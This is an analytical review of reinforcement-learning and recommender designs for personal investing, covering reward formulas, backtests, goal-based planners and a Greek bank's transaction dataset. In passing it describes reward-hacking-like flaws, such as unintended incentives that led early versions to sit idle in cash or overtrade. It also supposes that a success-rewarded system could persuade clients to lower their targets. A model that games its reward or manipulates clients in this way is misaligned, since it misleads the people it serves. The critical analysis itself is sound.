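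The model's encoder turns each share's price history and 50 numbers about the company, such as its sector and size, into a numerical description. Because the encoder uses these facts instead of the share's name, the model can accept shares that were not in its training data. Pishehvar trained the model on daily data for 30 large American companies from 2015 to 2024. Early versions produced almost the same description for every share, with an average similarity of 0.96 where 1 means identical, so the model split the money equally. Adding a training penalty for similarity reduced the average to 0.24.

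The allocation policy divides the money between shares and cash. It contains four specialist networks, for momentum, growth, defence and tax, and a router that selects among them according to the mandate. Pishehvar trains the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if worse. It also limits each update. In this system, the training objective stops improving once an update has changed an action's probability by about 20 per cent.

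The reward at each step is

R = S − λ₁H − λ₂τ − 0.3 · max(0, c − 0.05) − 0.005 · I + λ₃ρ

where S is a score that depends on the mandate, H measures how concentrated the shareholdings are, τ is turnover, and c is the fraction held in cash. I equals 1 if the portfolio has gone more than ten steps without a trade, and ρ is the fraction of sale proceeds that the system reinvests immediately. The λs are weights, with λ₂ set to 0.05 in training. A further penalty on cash applies when the market rises.

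| Mandate | Score S |
|---|---|
| One-year gain | Sharpe ratio |
| 30-day gain | 0.3 × Sharpe ratio + 0.7 × (50 × average 30-day return, kept between −2 and 2) |
| Capital preservation | 0.5 × Sharpe ratio − 3 × fall from the portfolio's peak |
| Tax-loss harvesting | Sharpe ratio + 0.5 for each loss-making holding less than a year old (1.5 from October to December) |
| Long-term gains only | Sharpe ratio − 0.15 for each holding sold within a year |
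| Beating an equal split | 50 × (return − return of an equal split) + 5 × standard deviation of the weights |

Some of these numbers conflict with the mandates. The application assigns an emergency fund to capital preservation. Most people would want that fund in cash, yet the penalty on cash applies to this mandate too. A portfolio held entirely in cash incurs a penalty of 0.285 at every step, the same as the penalty for being 9.5 per cent below its peak.

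In the last mandate, the bonus for unequal weights can outweigh the reward for good results. In the main test, the standard deviation of the weights was 0.057, which adds 0.285 to the reward at each step. The portfolio beat an equal split by about 0.22 percentage points a day, which adds only 0.11. The tax-loss formula also gives its bonus just for owning a losing share, unless the code requires the system to sell it to claim the loss.

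Pishehvar found other unintended incentives during development. One early version left its money in cash and another made no trades, so the final design penalises idle cash and ignores the network's blanket "hold" signals. The bonus for reinvesting sale proceeds then encouraged excessive trading, so Pishehvar capped turnover at 25 per cent of the portfolio per step.

### Taxes and the client's own habits

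In the United States, gains on investments held for more than a year are usually taxed at a lower rate. The application stores the date, price and size of each purchase and uses them to show the tax effect of a sale. In one illustration, a client has 50 Apple shares that she bought at $133.26 and that now trade at $190.38. She will qualify for the lower rate in 26 days. Selling now would leave her a gain of $2,170 after tax, while selling at the same price after 26 days would leave $2,427, so the system recommends waiting. The $257 saving disappears if the price falls by a little over 3 per cent in the meantime, which is an ordinary movement for a single share.

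In Pishehvar's illustration of four imaginary clients, the tax calculations differ but the recommendation is "hold" for all four, including one with a $1,428 loss and a mandate to harvest losses. Pishehvar nevertheless describes the illustration as showing materially different advice. The reward doesn't include any client's tax rate, so the policy can't learn to treat clients in different tax brackets differently. The personalisation layer makes that adjustment afterwards.

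This layer summarises a client's brokerage history in 16 numbers, including how often they trade, how long they hold shares and whether they sell winners too early. An adapter with 76 parameters uses the summary to adjust the model's output without changing the rest of the model. If the history suggests a different mandate from the one the client stated, and the system's confidence exceeds 70 per cent, the inferred mandate takes priority once the client has seen a preview and approved the change.

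This rule treats past trades as better evidence of what a client wants than what the client says. A client who trades too often while saving for a house could end up with the momentum network, which specialises in horizons of 14 to 30 days. The resulting trades would enter the client's history and make the same inference more likely next time. Pishehvar has not yet evaluated the adapter on real brokerage histories.

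### What the tests showed

Pishehvar's main test covers 14 trading days in June 2026, with an imaginary $100,000, ten large American shares and no trading costs. The combined model lost 5.07 per cent, while an equal split of the same shares lost 8.01 per cent and a fund tracking the S&P 500 index lost 2.76 per cent. A separate comparison covers longer periods:

| Length of test | Combined model against an equal split | Against the S&P 500 fund |
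|---|---|---|
| 14 days | +3.03 points | −4.07 points |
| 30 days | +0.17 | −6.05 |
| 60 days | −4.20 | −12.24 |
| 90 days | −2.11 | −5.97 |

The short-term advantage over an equal split had almost disappeared by 30 days, even without trading costs. Pishehvar attributes the shortfall against the index to the choice of ten mostly fast-growing companies. That is plausible, but a client who wanted a portfolio of American shares could have bought the index fund instead.

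The 14-day result is also statistically weak. For a related version that beat the equal split by 3.32 points, Pishehvar reports a 95 per cent interval from −2.3 to +9.2 points, which includes zero. The interval was calculated by resampling the portfolio's 13 daily returns while keeping the benchmark's return fixed. Resampling both together would probably give a narrower interval, since they hold the same shares, but the data would still cover only one fortnight.

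The application has placed only simulated orders, through the broker Alpaca. Pishehvar has not enabled real-money trading or opened the service to users. A pilot with 10 to 50 people is planned, but a review of the rules on registering as an investment adviser is incomplete.

The application includes sensible safeguards, such as a default limit of $5,000 per order. A language model also reviews each proposed trade and can block it, but cannot propose one. A fixed rule blocks any trade in a share whose price has moved by 10 per cent or more in ten days. Pishehvar argues that a reviewer that can only restrict trades can't make things worse. But the price rule would also block a sale during a crash, when a cautious client might need to sell.

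### A reward that includes the client's preferences

The design in *LLM-based Personalized Portfolio Recommender*, from December 2025, also uses PPO but learns about the client through conversation. A language model reads what the client writes and produces a set of scores between 0 and 1 for qualities such as appetite for risk. These scores become part of the state, and they also enter the reward:

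R = α · return − β · risk + η · match

where "match" measures how well the portfolio fits the scores, and α, β and η set the balance. If the client says that they would prefer safer assets this month, the language model changes the scores.

In simulations based on prices from 2015 to 2025, this system earned 14.6 per cent a year with a Sharpe ratio of 1.45. A PPO system without the language model earned 11.9 per cent with a ratio of 1.21, and a conventional portfolio optimiser earned 8.4 per cent with a ratio of 0.94. The system also scored 0.89 for alignment with users, compared with 0.66 for plain PPO.

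The alignment result is less informative than it looks because the score measures how well portfolios match the preferences the language model extracted, which the reward already trains the policy to match. If the language model misclassified a cautious client as a bold one, the system would recommend a risky portfolio and still score well. Because the researchers generated some of the dialogues with a language model and had no data on how real investors behaved, their test can't show how often such mistakes would happen.

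Both systems also depend on realised returns being a good guide to which portfolio is better, and there are several reasons to doubt this.

### Noise in the returns

As the first section showed, if one portfolio beats another by an average of 2 points a year, and the difference has a yearly standard deviation of 10 points, the advantage takes about a hundred years to reach two standard errors. A reinforcement learning system adjusts its policy after every batch of rewards, whether or not the difference is statistically significant, so noise can train it to prefer the worse portfolio.

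If the yearly differences are independent and normally distributed, the worse portfolio has a 42 per cent chance of being ahead after one year. After ten years, roughly the span of Pishehvar's training data, the chance is still 26 per cent.

Using daily data does not make the average advantage over the whole period any less uncertain. Ten years contain about 2,500 trading days, but the expected advantage on each day is less than a hundredth of a point, and the daily deviation is about 0.6 points. Daily prices do help to estimate how volatile a portfolio is, so a system can learn about risk much faster than about expected returns.

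### Losses that have not happened yet

Estimates of risk have their own weakness, which is that a record can only contain the losses that have already happened. Suppose a strategy earns 1 per cent in most months but has a 1 per cent chance each month of losing 60 per cent. Selling insurance against market crashes can produce returns like these. The average monthly return is

0.99 × 1% − 0.01 × 60% = 0.39%

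With a 1 per cent chance of a loss each month, the chance of going two years without one is 0.99²⁴, or 79 per cent. In those records, the strategy appears to earn 1 per cent a month with no risk. Its measured standard deviation is zero, so its measured Sharpe ratio is infinite. Its true annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.2, even before subtracting the return on cash. After ten years, 30 per cent of records would still show no loss.

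The average of 0.39 per cent also overstates the strategy's long-run growth, because recovering from a 60 per cent loss takes a 150 per cent gain. An investor who reinvests everything would see long-run growth of only about 0.07 per cent a month, less than 1 per cent a year. A system rewarded for realised returns could recommend this strategy to every cautious client for years, and all of them would suffer the loss in the same month.

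### The best of many backtests

Designers usually train several versions of a system with different settings, test each on past prices (backtesting), and keep the best. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) summarises a warning from Bailey and colleagues that the best result may be no better than the largest of many random numbers. For example, the best of 50 worthless strategies tested on one year of data has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 2.25. With five years of data, the expected ratio falls to about 1, still above the 0.83 that Moody and Saffell reported.

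Gort, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading*, measured overfitting in reinforcement learning agents. They trained agents on about three months of five-minute prices for ten cryptocurrencies and tried 50 combinations of settings for each method. They then divided the agents' validation returns into blocks, found the best settings on some blocks and checked how those settings ranked on the rest. Their probability of overfitting is the proportion of these splits in which the best settings ranked in the bottom half on the remaining blocks. They rejected any agent with a probability above 10 per cent, but still tested every agent on the next two months, when the market crashed twice.

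| Agent | Probability of overfitting | Return in the test |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, validated on many combinations of periods | 8.0% | −35.0% |
| PPO, validated on one later period | 17.5% | −49.4% |
| PPO, ordinary cross-validation | 7.9% | −55.5% |
| TD3, another algorithm | 9.6% | −59.1% |
| SAC, another algorithm | 21.3% | −59.5% |

An equal split of the ten currencies lost 47.8 per cent. Gort and colleagues conclude that less overfitted agents did better, but the table gives only mixed support. The agent with the lowest probability of overfitting lost more than an agent they rejected, and TD3 passed the check but did almost as badly as SAC. The agents also sold everything whenever a volatility index passed a threshold. A real trader could not have known this threshold in advance, because the researchers set it using the two crashes in the test period.

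Repeated testing makes the problem worse. *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) studies automated research agents that keep proposing trading rules and checking their results. The agents need not use reinforcement learning, but anyone comparing many trained policies faces the same problem. In 3,000 simulated histories, the researchers tested 24 rules that had no real advantage. When they checked the rules repeatedly against the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, at least one rule wrongly passed in 94.5 per cent of the histories.

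Their alternative gives each rule a score of 1 at registration. Each later return multiplies the score by 1 + λY, where Y is the return after costs, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and λ is the size of a bet on the rule. If the rule has no advantage, the score does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 480 is at most 1 in 480. For 24 such rules, the probability that at least one reaches 480 and is wrongly declared a winner is therefore at most 5 per cent, however often someone checks the scores.

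This protection makes real advantages slow to detect. When Benhamou and colleagues gave one simulated rule an advantage of about 14 per cent a year before costs, their test detected it in 70 per cent of cases, typically after more than nine years. None of the 24 calendar-based rules they tested on real market data from 2015 to May 2026 passed.

Pishehvar's longer tests report the best training checkpoint for each specialist network, and the rebalancing threshold differs with the length of the test. These choices would tend to make the results look better, so it is more significant that the system did worse than the equal split at 60 and 90 days.

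### What the usual repairs leave unsolved

**Risk penalties** are the most common remedy. They discourage a system from taking risks visible in its data, but in 79 per cent of two-year records the strategy with the hidden 60 per cent loss would escape any penalty based on past variance or past falls in value. Designers can add invented crashes to the training data, but they must then decide how likely and how severe the crashes should be, and those assumptions would determine how strongly the system avoids rare losses. The penalty should also depend on the client's own risk aversion, whereas Pishehvar's capital-preservation mandate multiplies every client's fall from peak by the same factor of 3.

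Deducting **trading costs and taxes** brings the reward closer to what the client keeps. This matters a great deal for a system that trades often, although Pippas and colleagues note that researchers often assume that costs are fixed and every trade goes through, while real costs vary. Pishehvar's turnover penalty has a larger gap, because the formula counts no turnover and adds a bonus if the system sells shares and reinvests all the proceeds in the same step. A real client would pay for both the sale and the purchase, and might owe tax on the sale. With daily steps, the 25 per cent cap would still allow trades worth about 63 times the portfolio each year. Even at 0.05 per cent per trade, the rate in Benhamou and colleagues' tests, those trades would cost the client about 3 per cent of their money a year.

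**Longer horizons** can stop a system from chasing short-term gains, but only if the discount factor γ suits the horizon. Pishehvar sets γ to 0.99. If each step is one trading day, a reward a year away counts for only 8 per cent of its value, even under the mandates for one-year and long-term gains. Raising γ would correct this but make learning harder, because ten years of prices contain only ten separate one-year periods. Rewarding progress towards a savings target, covered in the next section, is limited by the same shortage of data.

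In **conservative training on old data**, a system learns from a fixed set of records without experimenting on clients, and the algorithm lowers its estimates for actions that rarely appear in those records. This is useful for predicting how clients will respond to unfamiliar recommendations. It helps much less with returns on widely traded shares, because past prices already show what almost any small portfolio would have earned. The uncertainty is whether future prices will resemble past ones. The strategy with the hidden loss could appear thousands of times in the records, always with a gain, so a conservative algorithm would not lower its estimate for that strategy.

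Designers can also generate artificial market histories to train on. As Pippas and colleagues point out, this only works if the model generating them represents the market accurately, and designers have to estimate that model from the same limited real history.

A more cautious design would start every client in a low-cost, diversified portfolio suited to their risk aversion and depart from it only on strong evidence. This would prevent many of the mistakes described above. But if even a 14 per cent yearly advantage can take nine years to confirm, the system would learn very little from realised returns in the time most clients used it.

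## A retirement plan rewarded for reaching a target

People saving for retirement or a house deposit usually have a sum and a date in mind. A reward based on realised returns takes account of neither, so a 5 per cent gain receives the same reward whether the client already has enough or is far behind. Goal-based systems instead reward progress towards the client's target. *G-Learner and GIRL* (Dixon and Halperin, 2020) presents two algorithms of this kind for retirement plans. G-Learner determines how much a saver should pay in and how to invest it. GIRL works in reverse, inferring the saver's goal from past contributions and trades.

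### The three terms of the reward

At the start of each quarter, the planner knows x, the dollar amount in each asset, and chooses u, the change in each amount. The client's contribution c is the sum of these changes, because she has to supply any money that the sales do not. If P is the portfolio's target value for the end of the quarter and V its actual value, the reward is

R = −c − λ · E[max(P − V, 0)] − uᵀΩu

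The first term subtracts one unit of reward for each dollar the client contributes, which discourages the planner from meeting every target simply by requiring more money. The second subtracts λ units for each dollar by which the plan falls short of a target. The third is a proxy for trading costs and grows with the square of each trade, at a rate set by the matrix Ω.

Dixon and Halperin then replace the shortfall with the squared gap, E[(P − V)²], which makes the problem much easier to solve but penalises a portfolio for finishing above its target too. To limit this side effect, they set the target well above the value the portfolio is likely to reach:

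P = (1 − ρ) · B + ρ · η · (current value)

Here B is a benchmark that grows on a fixed schedule, η is the desired growth factor, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between them.

As a result, P moves partly with the portfolio and is no longer the sum the client needs. At ρ = 0.4, a $100 loss lowers the next target by about $40, so the planner stops counting that part of the loss as a shortfall without consulting the client.

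One advantage of squaring the gap is that the reward penalises risk even though nobody has estimated the client's risk aversion θ. This happens because the average squared gap equals the square of the average gap plus the variance of V.

To see what λ does, suppose one quarter remains, the only asset is cash without interest, and trading is free. The best contribution is then the gap minus 1/(2λ). At λ = 0.001, the planner recommends contributing all but $500 of the gap. If the gap is smaller than $500, the formula gives a negative contribution, which means a withdrawal.

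### Staying near a reference policy

G-Learner uses G-learning, a variant of Q-learning that Fox, Pakman and Tishby proposed in 2015 for noisy data, where the action with the highest estimated value may just be the luckiest one. The designers supply a reference policy π₀, a rough rule for what to buy and sell, and the algorithm subtracts a charge from the reward for departing from it. The charge is log(π/π₀)/β, and the best policy becomes

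π(u|x) = π₀(u|x) · exp(β · [G(x, u) − F(x)])

G, the counterpart of Q, is the total reward expected after trade u, less later charges. F makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference policy makes two trades equally likely, and one has a G $2 higher than the other. The planner picks the better trade 7.4 times as often as the other when β = 1, but only 1.2 times as often when β = 0.1.

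Dixon and Halperin set β to 1,000 to keep the calculation stable. At that setting, an advantage of a tenth of a cent makes one trade 2.7 times as likely as another, so the reference policy hardly restrains the planner in their experiment.

### Why squares make the problem solvable

A table of Q-values for a portfolio of 100 assets would be too large to store. Even with only ten possible amounts per asset, it would need 10¹⁰⁰ rows.

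Because the reward is quadratic, the algorithm doesn't need a table. In the last quarter, the best trade is a linear function of the holdings, as in the cash example. Substituting that trade into the reward gives a value that is quadratic in the holdings. Since returns multiply the holdings, the value one quarter earlier is also quadratic, and the same calculation can be repeated back to the first quarter. If the reference policy follows a normal distribution, the averages over possible trades also have an exact formula. The algorithm then needs only 5,151 coefficients to describe the value in each quarter, and it trains in a few seconds.

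Working in dollars also helps the planner because it removes the constraint that portfolio percentages must add up to 100. Dollar changes can add up to any amount because the contribution covers the difference.

### The simulated saver

The experiment starts with $1,000, split equally between 99 simulated shares and a bond, and runs for 30 quarters. Dixon and Halperin chose the reward parameters arbitrarily, and the benchmark B grows at 50 per cent. If that is a yearly rate, B reaches about $42,500 by the end.

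G-Learner achieved a higher Sharpe ratio than an equally split portfolio that was never rebalanced, but it used unusually informative forecasts. These included each share's average advantage, between −5 and +15 per cent a quarter, and a fifth of the market's actual return in the following quarter. Dixon and Halperin acknowledge that the improvement depends on forecasts with some predictive power. Real forecasts must come from the noisy returns described in the previous section.

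In an illustrative run without limits on payments, the planner sets contributions of $0 in the first quarter, $73 in the second, $862 in the twentieth and $1,416 in the last. They total about $18,000, with more than half paid in the final two years. Contributions are concentrated late partly because the benchmark rises, and partly because the discount factor of 0.95 a quarter makes a dollar paid in the last quarter count as only 23 cents at the start.

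The state doesn't include income, so the planner can't check whether the client could afford these payments. Designers can cap the payments with little extra computation, but a client may then miss the target.

### Inferring the goal from behaviour

GIRL is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with a guess at the four reward parameters and runs G-Learner to find the policy they imply. It then calculates how likely that policy was to produce the saver's actual trades and contributions, and adjusts the parameters to raise that probability. It repeats these steps, which took about 200 rounds in the experiment.

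Dixon and Halperin tested GIRL on behaviour that G-Learner had generated, so they knew the correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization with a Financial Goal* (Leukam, Koffi and Djagba, 2025) repeats the test for a simulated saver who wants to buy a car.

| Parameter | Dixon and Halperin: true, recovered | Leukam and colleagues: true, recovered |
|---|---|---|
| λ, price of missing the target | 0.001, 0.000987 | 0.002, 0.0012 |
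| ρ, share of the target tied to the portfolio | 0.4, 0.406 | 0.5, 0.4 |
| η, desired growth factor | 1.01, 1.0912 | 1.3, 1.5 |
| ω, weight on trading costs | 0.15, 0.149 | 1.1, 1.01 |

In the first test, GIRL recovered three parameters closely but estimated desired growth at 9 per cent a quarter when the true figure was 1 per cent. Compounded over a year, those rates are 42 and 4 per cent. The effect on the target is smaller, because η applies to only part of it. If the benchmark and the portfolio are both worth $1,000, the true target for the next quarter is $1,004 and the recovered one is $1,037.

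An algorithm can therefore imitate a saver well and still be wrong about what the saver wants. The second test also shows this, because the recovered λ was 40 per cent too low, yet the Sharpe ratio was 0.483 with the recovered parameters and 0.481 with the true ones.

A real saver's goals would be much harder to infer than those of the simulated saver in the first test, who follows exactly the formula that GIRL assumes, with almost no random variation. If ω applies equally to every asset, the simulated saver's trades vary by at most about six cents per asset. A real client also pays in less after losing a job or having a child. GIRL has no record of either event, so it could infer that she cares less about her retirement.

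Dixon and Halperin suggest using GIRL to imitate the best human investors and offering the result to clients as a robo-adviser. That would give clients a policy built around someone else's goal, and the investors with the best records may simply have been lucky.

### Counting only success

A simpler goal-based reward is 1 if the client has enough money at the deadline and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is the probability of success, which is much easier to explain to a client than λ or η. In *A New Approach to Goals-Based Wealth Management*, Das, Ostrov and colleagues (2018) treat risk as the probability of missing the goal, not only as the standard deviation of returns.

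This reward can favour risky investments for savers who are behind. Suppose a client has 90 and needs 100 in a year. A safe investment paying 2 per cent leaves her with 91.8, so she is certain to miss the target. A gamble with even odds of gaining 12 per cent or losing 30 per cent leaves her with either 100.8 or 63.

| Measure | Safe investment | Gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of reaching 100 | 0 | 0.5 | Gamble |
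| Average wealth | 91.8 | 81.9 | Safe |
| Average shortfall | 8.2 | 18.5 | Safe |
| Average squared gap, as in G-Learner | 67 | 685 | Safe |

A system rewarded only for reaching the target chooses the gamble, although this leaves the client with almost 10 less on average. That choice could be right if the money is for an operation that costs 100, since 91.8 would not pay for it. It is hard to defend for a pension, where 91.8 provides nearly the same income as 100 and far more than 63.

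Browne (1999), in *Reaching goals by a deadline*, found the policy that maximises the probability of success when an investor can trade continuously, and connected it to digital options, which pay a fixed sum if a condition holds and nothing otherwise. Money left over after a failure earns no reward, so the ideal policy leaves none. With one share fund, free trading and unlimited borrowing, the highest possible probability over a year is

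Φ( Φ⁻¹(safe wealth ÷ target) + Sharpe ratio )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the client with 90, safe wealth is 91.8. Even if shares earn no more than cash on average, so that the Sharpe ratio is 0, she can have a 91.8 per cent chance of ending with 100 and an 8.2 per cent chance of ending with nothing. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.3, her chance of success is about 95 per cent. A report that showed only this figure would hide the fact that failure means losing everything.

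### Ten years to double the money

Longer plans give the client time to recover, and limits on the available portfolios prevent such extreme bets. Das, Ostrov and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Portfolio Allocation in Goals-Based Wealth Management*, consider a saver who wants to turn 100 into 200 in ten years. She chooses each year among 15 portfolios, whose standard deviations range from 3.7 to 19.5 per cent. The calculation begins at the deadline, where the value V is 1 or 0, and works backwards:

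V(W, t) = max over portfolios of Σ p(W′ | W, portfolio) · V(W′, t + 1)

W is wealth now, W′ is wealth a year later, and p is the probability of moving from one to the other. This is dynamic programming, which uses known probabilities instead of learning by trial and error. But Das and Varma (2020) report in *Dynamic Goals-Based Wealth Management Using Reinforcement Learning* that a reinforcement learning algorithm converges to the same solution. The risk-taking therefore comes from the reward, whichever method is used to find the policy.

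The best policy succeeds 66.9 per cent of the time. It starts with a portfolio whose standard deviation is 16.9 per cent, then takes more risk if the saver falls behind and less if she gets ahead. She has a 77.7 per cent chance of finishing with at least 150, so about two-thirds of the failures end below 150. Das and colleagues also find that allowing riskier portfolios raises the chance of success but worsens bad outcomes more than it improves good ones.

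The policy compares well with a target-date fund, which reduces risk as retirement approaches regardless of how much the saver has. In one example, a 50-year-old has $100,000, pays in $15,000 a year until 65 and then withdraws $50,000 a year until 80, all in today's money. Her chance of not running out of money is 58.6 per cent with the goal-based policy and 26.6 per cent with the target-date fund.

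These figures assume that average returns from 1998 to 2017 will continue. In the ten-year example, 13 of the 15 portfolios bet against international shares. The riskiest puts 117 per cent of the money into American shares and −25 per cent into international ones, which few retirement savers could do.

### What the client has to specify

A goal reward improves on raw returns mainly because it lets a saver who is ahead of her target stop taking risks, whereas a system that maximises returns would keep taking them. The reward can also account for her contributions and deadline. But it works properly only if the client understands the target, the designers set a sensible penalty for missing it, and both know how the target may change.

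A target is easiest to understand as a sum of money on a given date, preferably in today's prices. G-Learner's internal target, which uses a benchmark growing at 50 per cent, doesn't meet this standard, and the desired growth of 30 per cent a quarter in Leukam and colleagues' version is even further from what a saver would ask for. A service could use such numbers in its calculations, but it should show the client her own target, her chance of reaching it and how much she might have if she misses it.

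*Hedging goals* (Krabichler and Wunsch, 2023) penalises missing the target using lower partial moments, which are averages of the shortfall raised to a chosen power. A power of 0 counts only whether the client failed, while higher powers penalise large shortfalls more heavily. In the example of the client with 90, any power above about 0.46 favours the safe investment.

Das and colleagues suggest adding a lower goal with its own weight, which may be easier to discuss with clients. If finishing with at least 85 scores 0.6 and reaching 100 adds 0.4, the safe investment scores 0.6 and the gamble 0.5. The client only has to say how much of the benefit of reaching 100 she would still get from 85.

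The rule for revising the target matters most when the client falls behind. The client with 90 could pay in another 8.04 now, wait a little over five years at 2 per cent, or accept 91.8. A reward with a fixed target, deadline and contribution excludes all three options, which is why the gamble looks attractive. *Optimal Investment to Reach a Financial Goal* (2026) relaxes the deadline by letting the investor have preferences about when she reaches the goal. *Dynamic Optimization for Multi-Goals Wealth Management* (Das, Ostrov and colleagues, 2021) uses the investor's preferences to decide which goals to give up when she can't fund them all. *Goal-based portfolio selection with mental accounting* (2025) models a separate portfolio for each goal, so a loss in the car fund need not reduce the money set aside for essential needs.

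Simulations of returns can't show how real savers would respond. Leukam and colleagues generate their market data, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), which applies risk-sensitive reinforcement learning to the goal problem from Das and colleagues, draws its returns from a normal distribution. A trial with clients would need to record whether they kept paying in, whether they stayed invested after losses, and how often they changed their targets. It should also measure success against clients' original targets, because a system rewarded for success could otherwise improve its results by persuading clients to lower their targets.

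## A bank's records: what clients buy and what earns money

Simulated savers behave as their designers assume, so only real records can show what a system would learn from real clients. Banks rarely release these records. In *FAR-Trans*, Sanz-Cruzado, Droukas and McCreadie (2024) published what they believe is the first public dataset to combine investors' transactions with asset prices. It comes from a large European bank and covers 29,090 clients in the Greek market between January 2018 and November 2022.

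These clients made 228,913 purchases and 159,136 sales of shares, bonds and mutual funds. More than half of them made three transactions or fewer in almost five years, while about 650 made more than 100. The dataset has prices for 806 assets, but clients traded only 321 of them, and twelve assets account for over half of all transactions. Some of the purchases were reconstructed. When a client sold shares they had apparently never bought, the researchers added a purchase at the start of the price data, usually 2 January 2018.

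### Two ways to score a list

Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues used the records to test eleven recommenders. None of them uses reinforcement learning, but a bank training such a system on its clients' behaviour would have similar records. The researchers picked 61 dates, two weeks apart, from August 2019 to November 2021. At each date, each recommender used the data up to that point to rank the assets a client had not yet bought. The researchers then scored its top ten using data from the following six months.

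The first measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), shows how well a ranking matches what the client went on to buy. Each asset the client bought adds 1/log₂(j + 1) to a total, where j is its position in the list. Dividing this total by the highest possible for that client gives a score between 0 and 1. For example, if a client buys two new assets that the recommender ranked second and fifth, they add 0.63 and 0.39, for a total of 1.02. A perfect ranking would have put them first and second, for a total of 1.63, so the score is 0.62.

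The second measure is the monthly return on an equal split of the top ten assets. If the split gains R over d days, then

monthly return = (1 + R)^(30/d) − 1

A gain of 5 per cent over 182 days is therefore about 0.81 per cent a month. This measure depends only on prices, so it is the same for every client who receives the same list.

### The split between purchases and returns

| Recommender | Data used | nDCG | Monthly return |
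|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | Purchases | 0.3404 | 0.04% |
| Popularity | Purchases | 0.2710 | 0.06% |
| Association rules | Purchases | 0.2556 | 0.07% |
| Hybrid aimed at purchases | Both | 0.2313 | 0.63% |
| Matrix factorisation | Purchases | 0.1780 | 0.38% |
| User-based neighbours | Purchases | 0.1599 | 1.19% |
| Hybrid aimed at returns | Both | 0.0261 | 1.32% |
| Random forest | Prices | 0.0237 | 2.59% |
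| LightGBM | Prices | 0.0221 | 2.25% |
| Linear regression | Prices | 0.0215 | 2.49% |
| Random choice | None | 0.0106 | 0.71% |

LightGCN, which predicted purchases best, is a collaborative filtering model that uses a network linking clients to the assets they have bought. The random forest, which found the most profitable assets, combines many decision trees to predict six-month returns from past prices. Compounded over six months, the monthly returns on LightGCN's recommendations come to about 0.2 per cent, compared with about 17 per cent for the random forest's.

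The average asset earned 0.79 per cent a month and the average client 0.18 per cent. LightGCN's list therefore did worse than both, and worse than a random choice. Of the methods trained purely on purchases, only the user-based neighbour method, which recommends what clients with similar histories have bought, beat the average asset.

The typical client did better than these averages suggest. *Investors Are (Not) Always Right* (Sanz-Cruzado, McCreadie and colleagues, 2025), a longer analysis of the same data, reports that the median client earned 0.136 per cent a month and the median asset 0.143 per cent. About 55 per cent of clients made money, although only 46 per cent of assets rose. This would happen if a few assets gained a great deal and most clients did not own them. The size of the average shortfall is less certain, because the paper gives the average asset's return as 0.79 per cent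 in one table and 0.43 per cent in another.

### What a reward for purchases would teach

Suppose the bank trained a system with a reward of 1 for each purchase and a discount factor of 0. The expected reward for displaying an asset would then be the probability that the client buys it. The best policy would display the assets the client is most likely to buy, which are the ones LightGCN is trained to rank highest. Tuning a language model to predict the same purchases would favour the same assets. An asset's future return doesn't enter the calculation, and its past return matters only if it makes clients more likely to buy.

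With a higher discount factor, the system could in principle learn that clients who lose money buy less later. But these records would provide little evidence of this, since most clients traded rarely.

Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues chose the settings of every recommender, including LightGCN, to maximise six-month returns on three dates. LightGCN's recommendations still earned almost nothing on average, and this is not because it was tuned to predict purchases.

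### Purchases as a proxy for profit

If clients invested well, a bank could recommend profitable assets simply by predicting what clients would buy. In 2022, Sanz-Cruzado, McCreadie and colleagues tested this idea in *On Transaction-Based Metrics as a Proxy for Profitability of Financial Asset Recommendations*, using earlier Greek data on 52,390 clients. Across twelve recommenders and 29 dates, the correlation between return and nDCG, a measure of how well a recommender predicts purchases, was −0.22. In the 2025 analysis, which repeated the test on FAR-Trans with about 1.5 million combinations of client, recommender and date, the correlation was −0.13.

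Both correlations are weak. With a correlation of −0.13, differences in nDCG account for less than 2 per cent of the variation in returns. The 2025 paper reports this as statistically significant, but thousands of clients at the same date all face the same market, so the 1.5 million combinations contain far less evidence than 1.5 million independent observations would. The results show that predicting purchases is no substitute for predicting profit, but they are too weak to show that better predictions of purchases generally cause losses.

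Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues also prove that the correlation between a list's return and its nDCG is exactly zero over all possible clients and rankings. The return depends only on the prices of the assets in the list, while nDCG depends only on where the client's purchases appear in it. If every possible set of purchases counts equally, neither score helps predict the other. Any correlation in real data must therefore come from how clients choose and which lists the recommenders produce.

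To see how better investors would affect the result, the researchers replaced the real clients with synthetic ones who always bought from the 50 assets with the highest returns over the next six months. The correlation rose only to 0.13, so predicting purchases was a poor way to find profitable assets even when clients effectively knew future returns. A likely reason is that the recommenders still learned from past purchases, and the best assets in one half-year are often not the best in the next.

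For real clients, the correlation ranged from −0.65 to 0.4 depending on the date. It was usually positive when clients were beating the market and negative when they weren't, and this rule predicted the sign correctly on about 85 per cent of dates. Predicting the sign from whether the market was rising worked only about half the time. The rule based on client performance would be hard for a bank to use, because it can't tell whether its clients beat the market over six months until those months have passed.

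### How reliable are the returns?

The random forest's high return came with high risk. According to the 2025 analysis, the average volatility of its chosen assets was 0.61, compared with 0.50 for LightGCN's and 0.29 for the market. Only about half of the assets on either list rose in price, so the random forest did better because its winners gained more. It also gives every client the same list, including those the bank classifies as conservative. For these clients, a penalty for risk could cancel much of the extra return. The same penalty would make LightGCN's result look even worse.

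The tests do not deduct trading costs or taxes. The return formula uses only prices, so it leaves out dividends and interest, which are an important part of the return on bonds and some shares.

The 61 test dates provide less evidence than 61 independent tests would, because each test lasts six months and starts two weeks after the previous one, so neighbouring tests share most of the same days. Only five six-month tests would fit without overlapping in the period from August 2019 to May 2022, which includes the crash of March 2020 and the recovery. During the crash, the assets recommended by the purchase-based models lost about 5 per cent a month. The price-based models beat the collaborative filtering models on at least 36 of the 61 dates, so their lead was far from constant.

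The researchers also tuned the recommenders on some of the returns they later used to test them. They chose each recommender's settings using returns after 1 April 2019, 1 October 2019 and 31 January 2020. The last two dates fall inside the evaluation period, and the six months after the first overlap with the earliest tests. This could inflate the price-based models' results in particular if their returns vary more with their settings.

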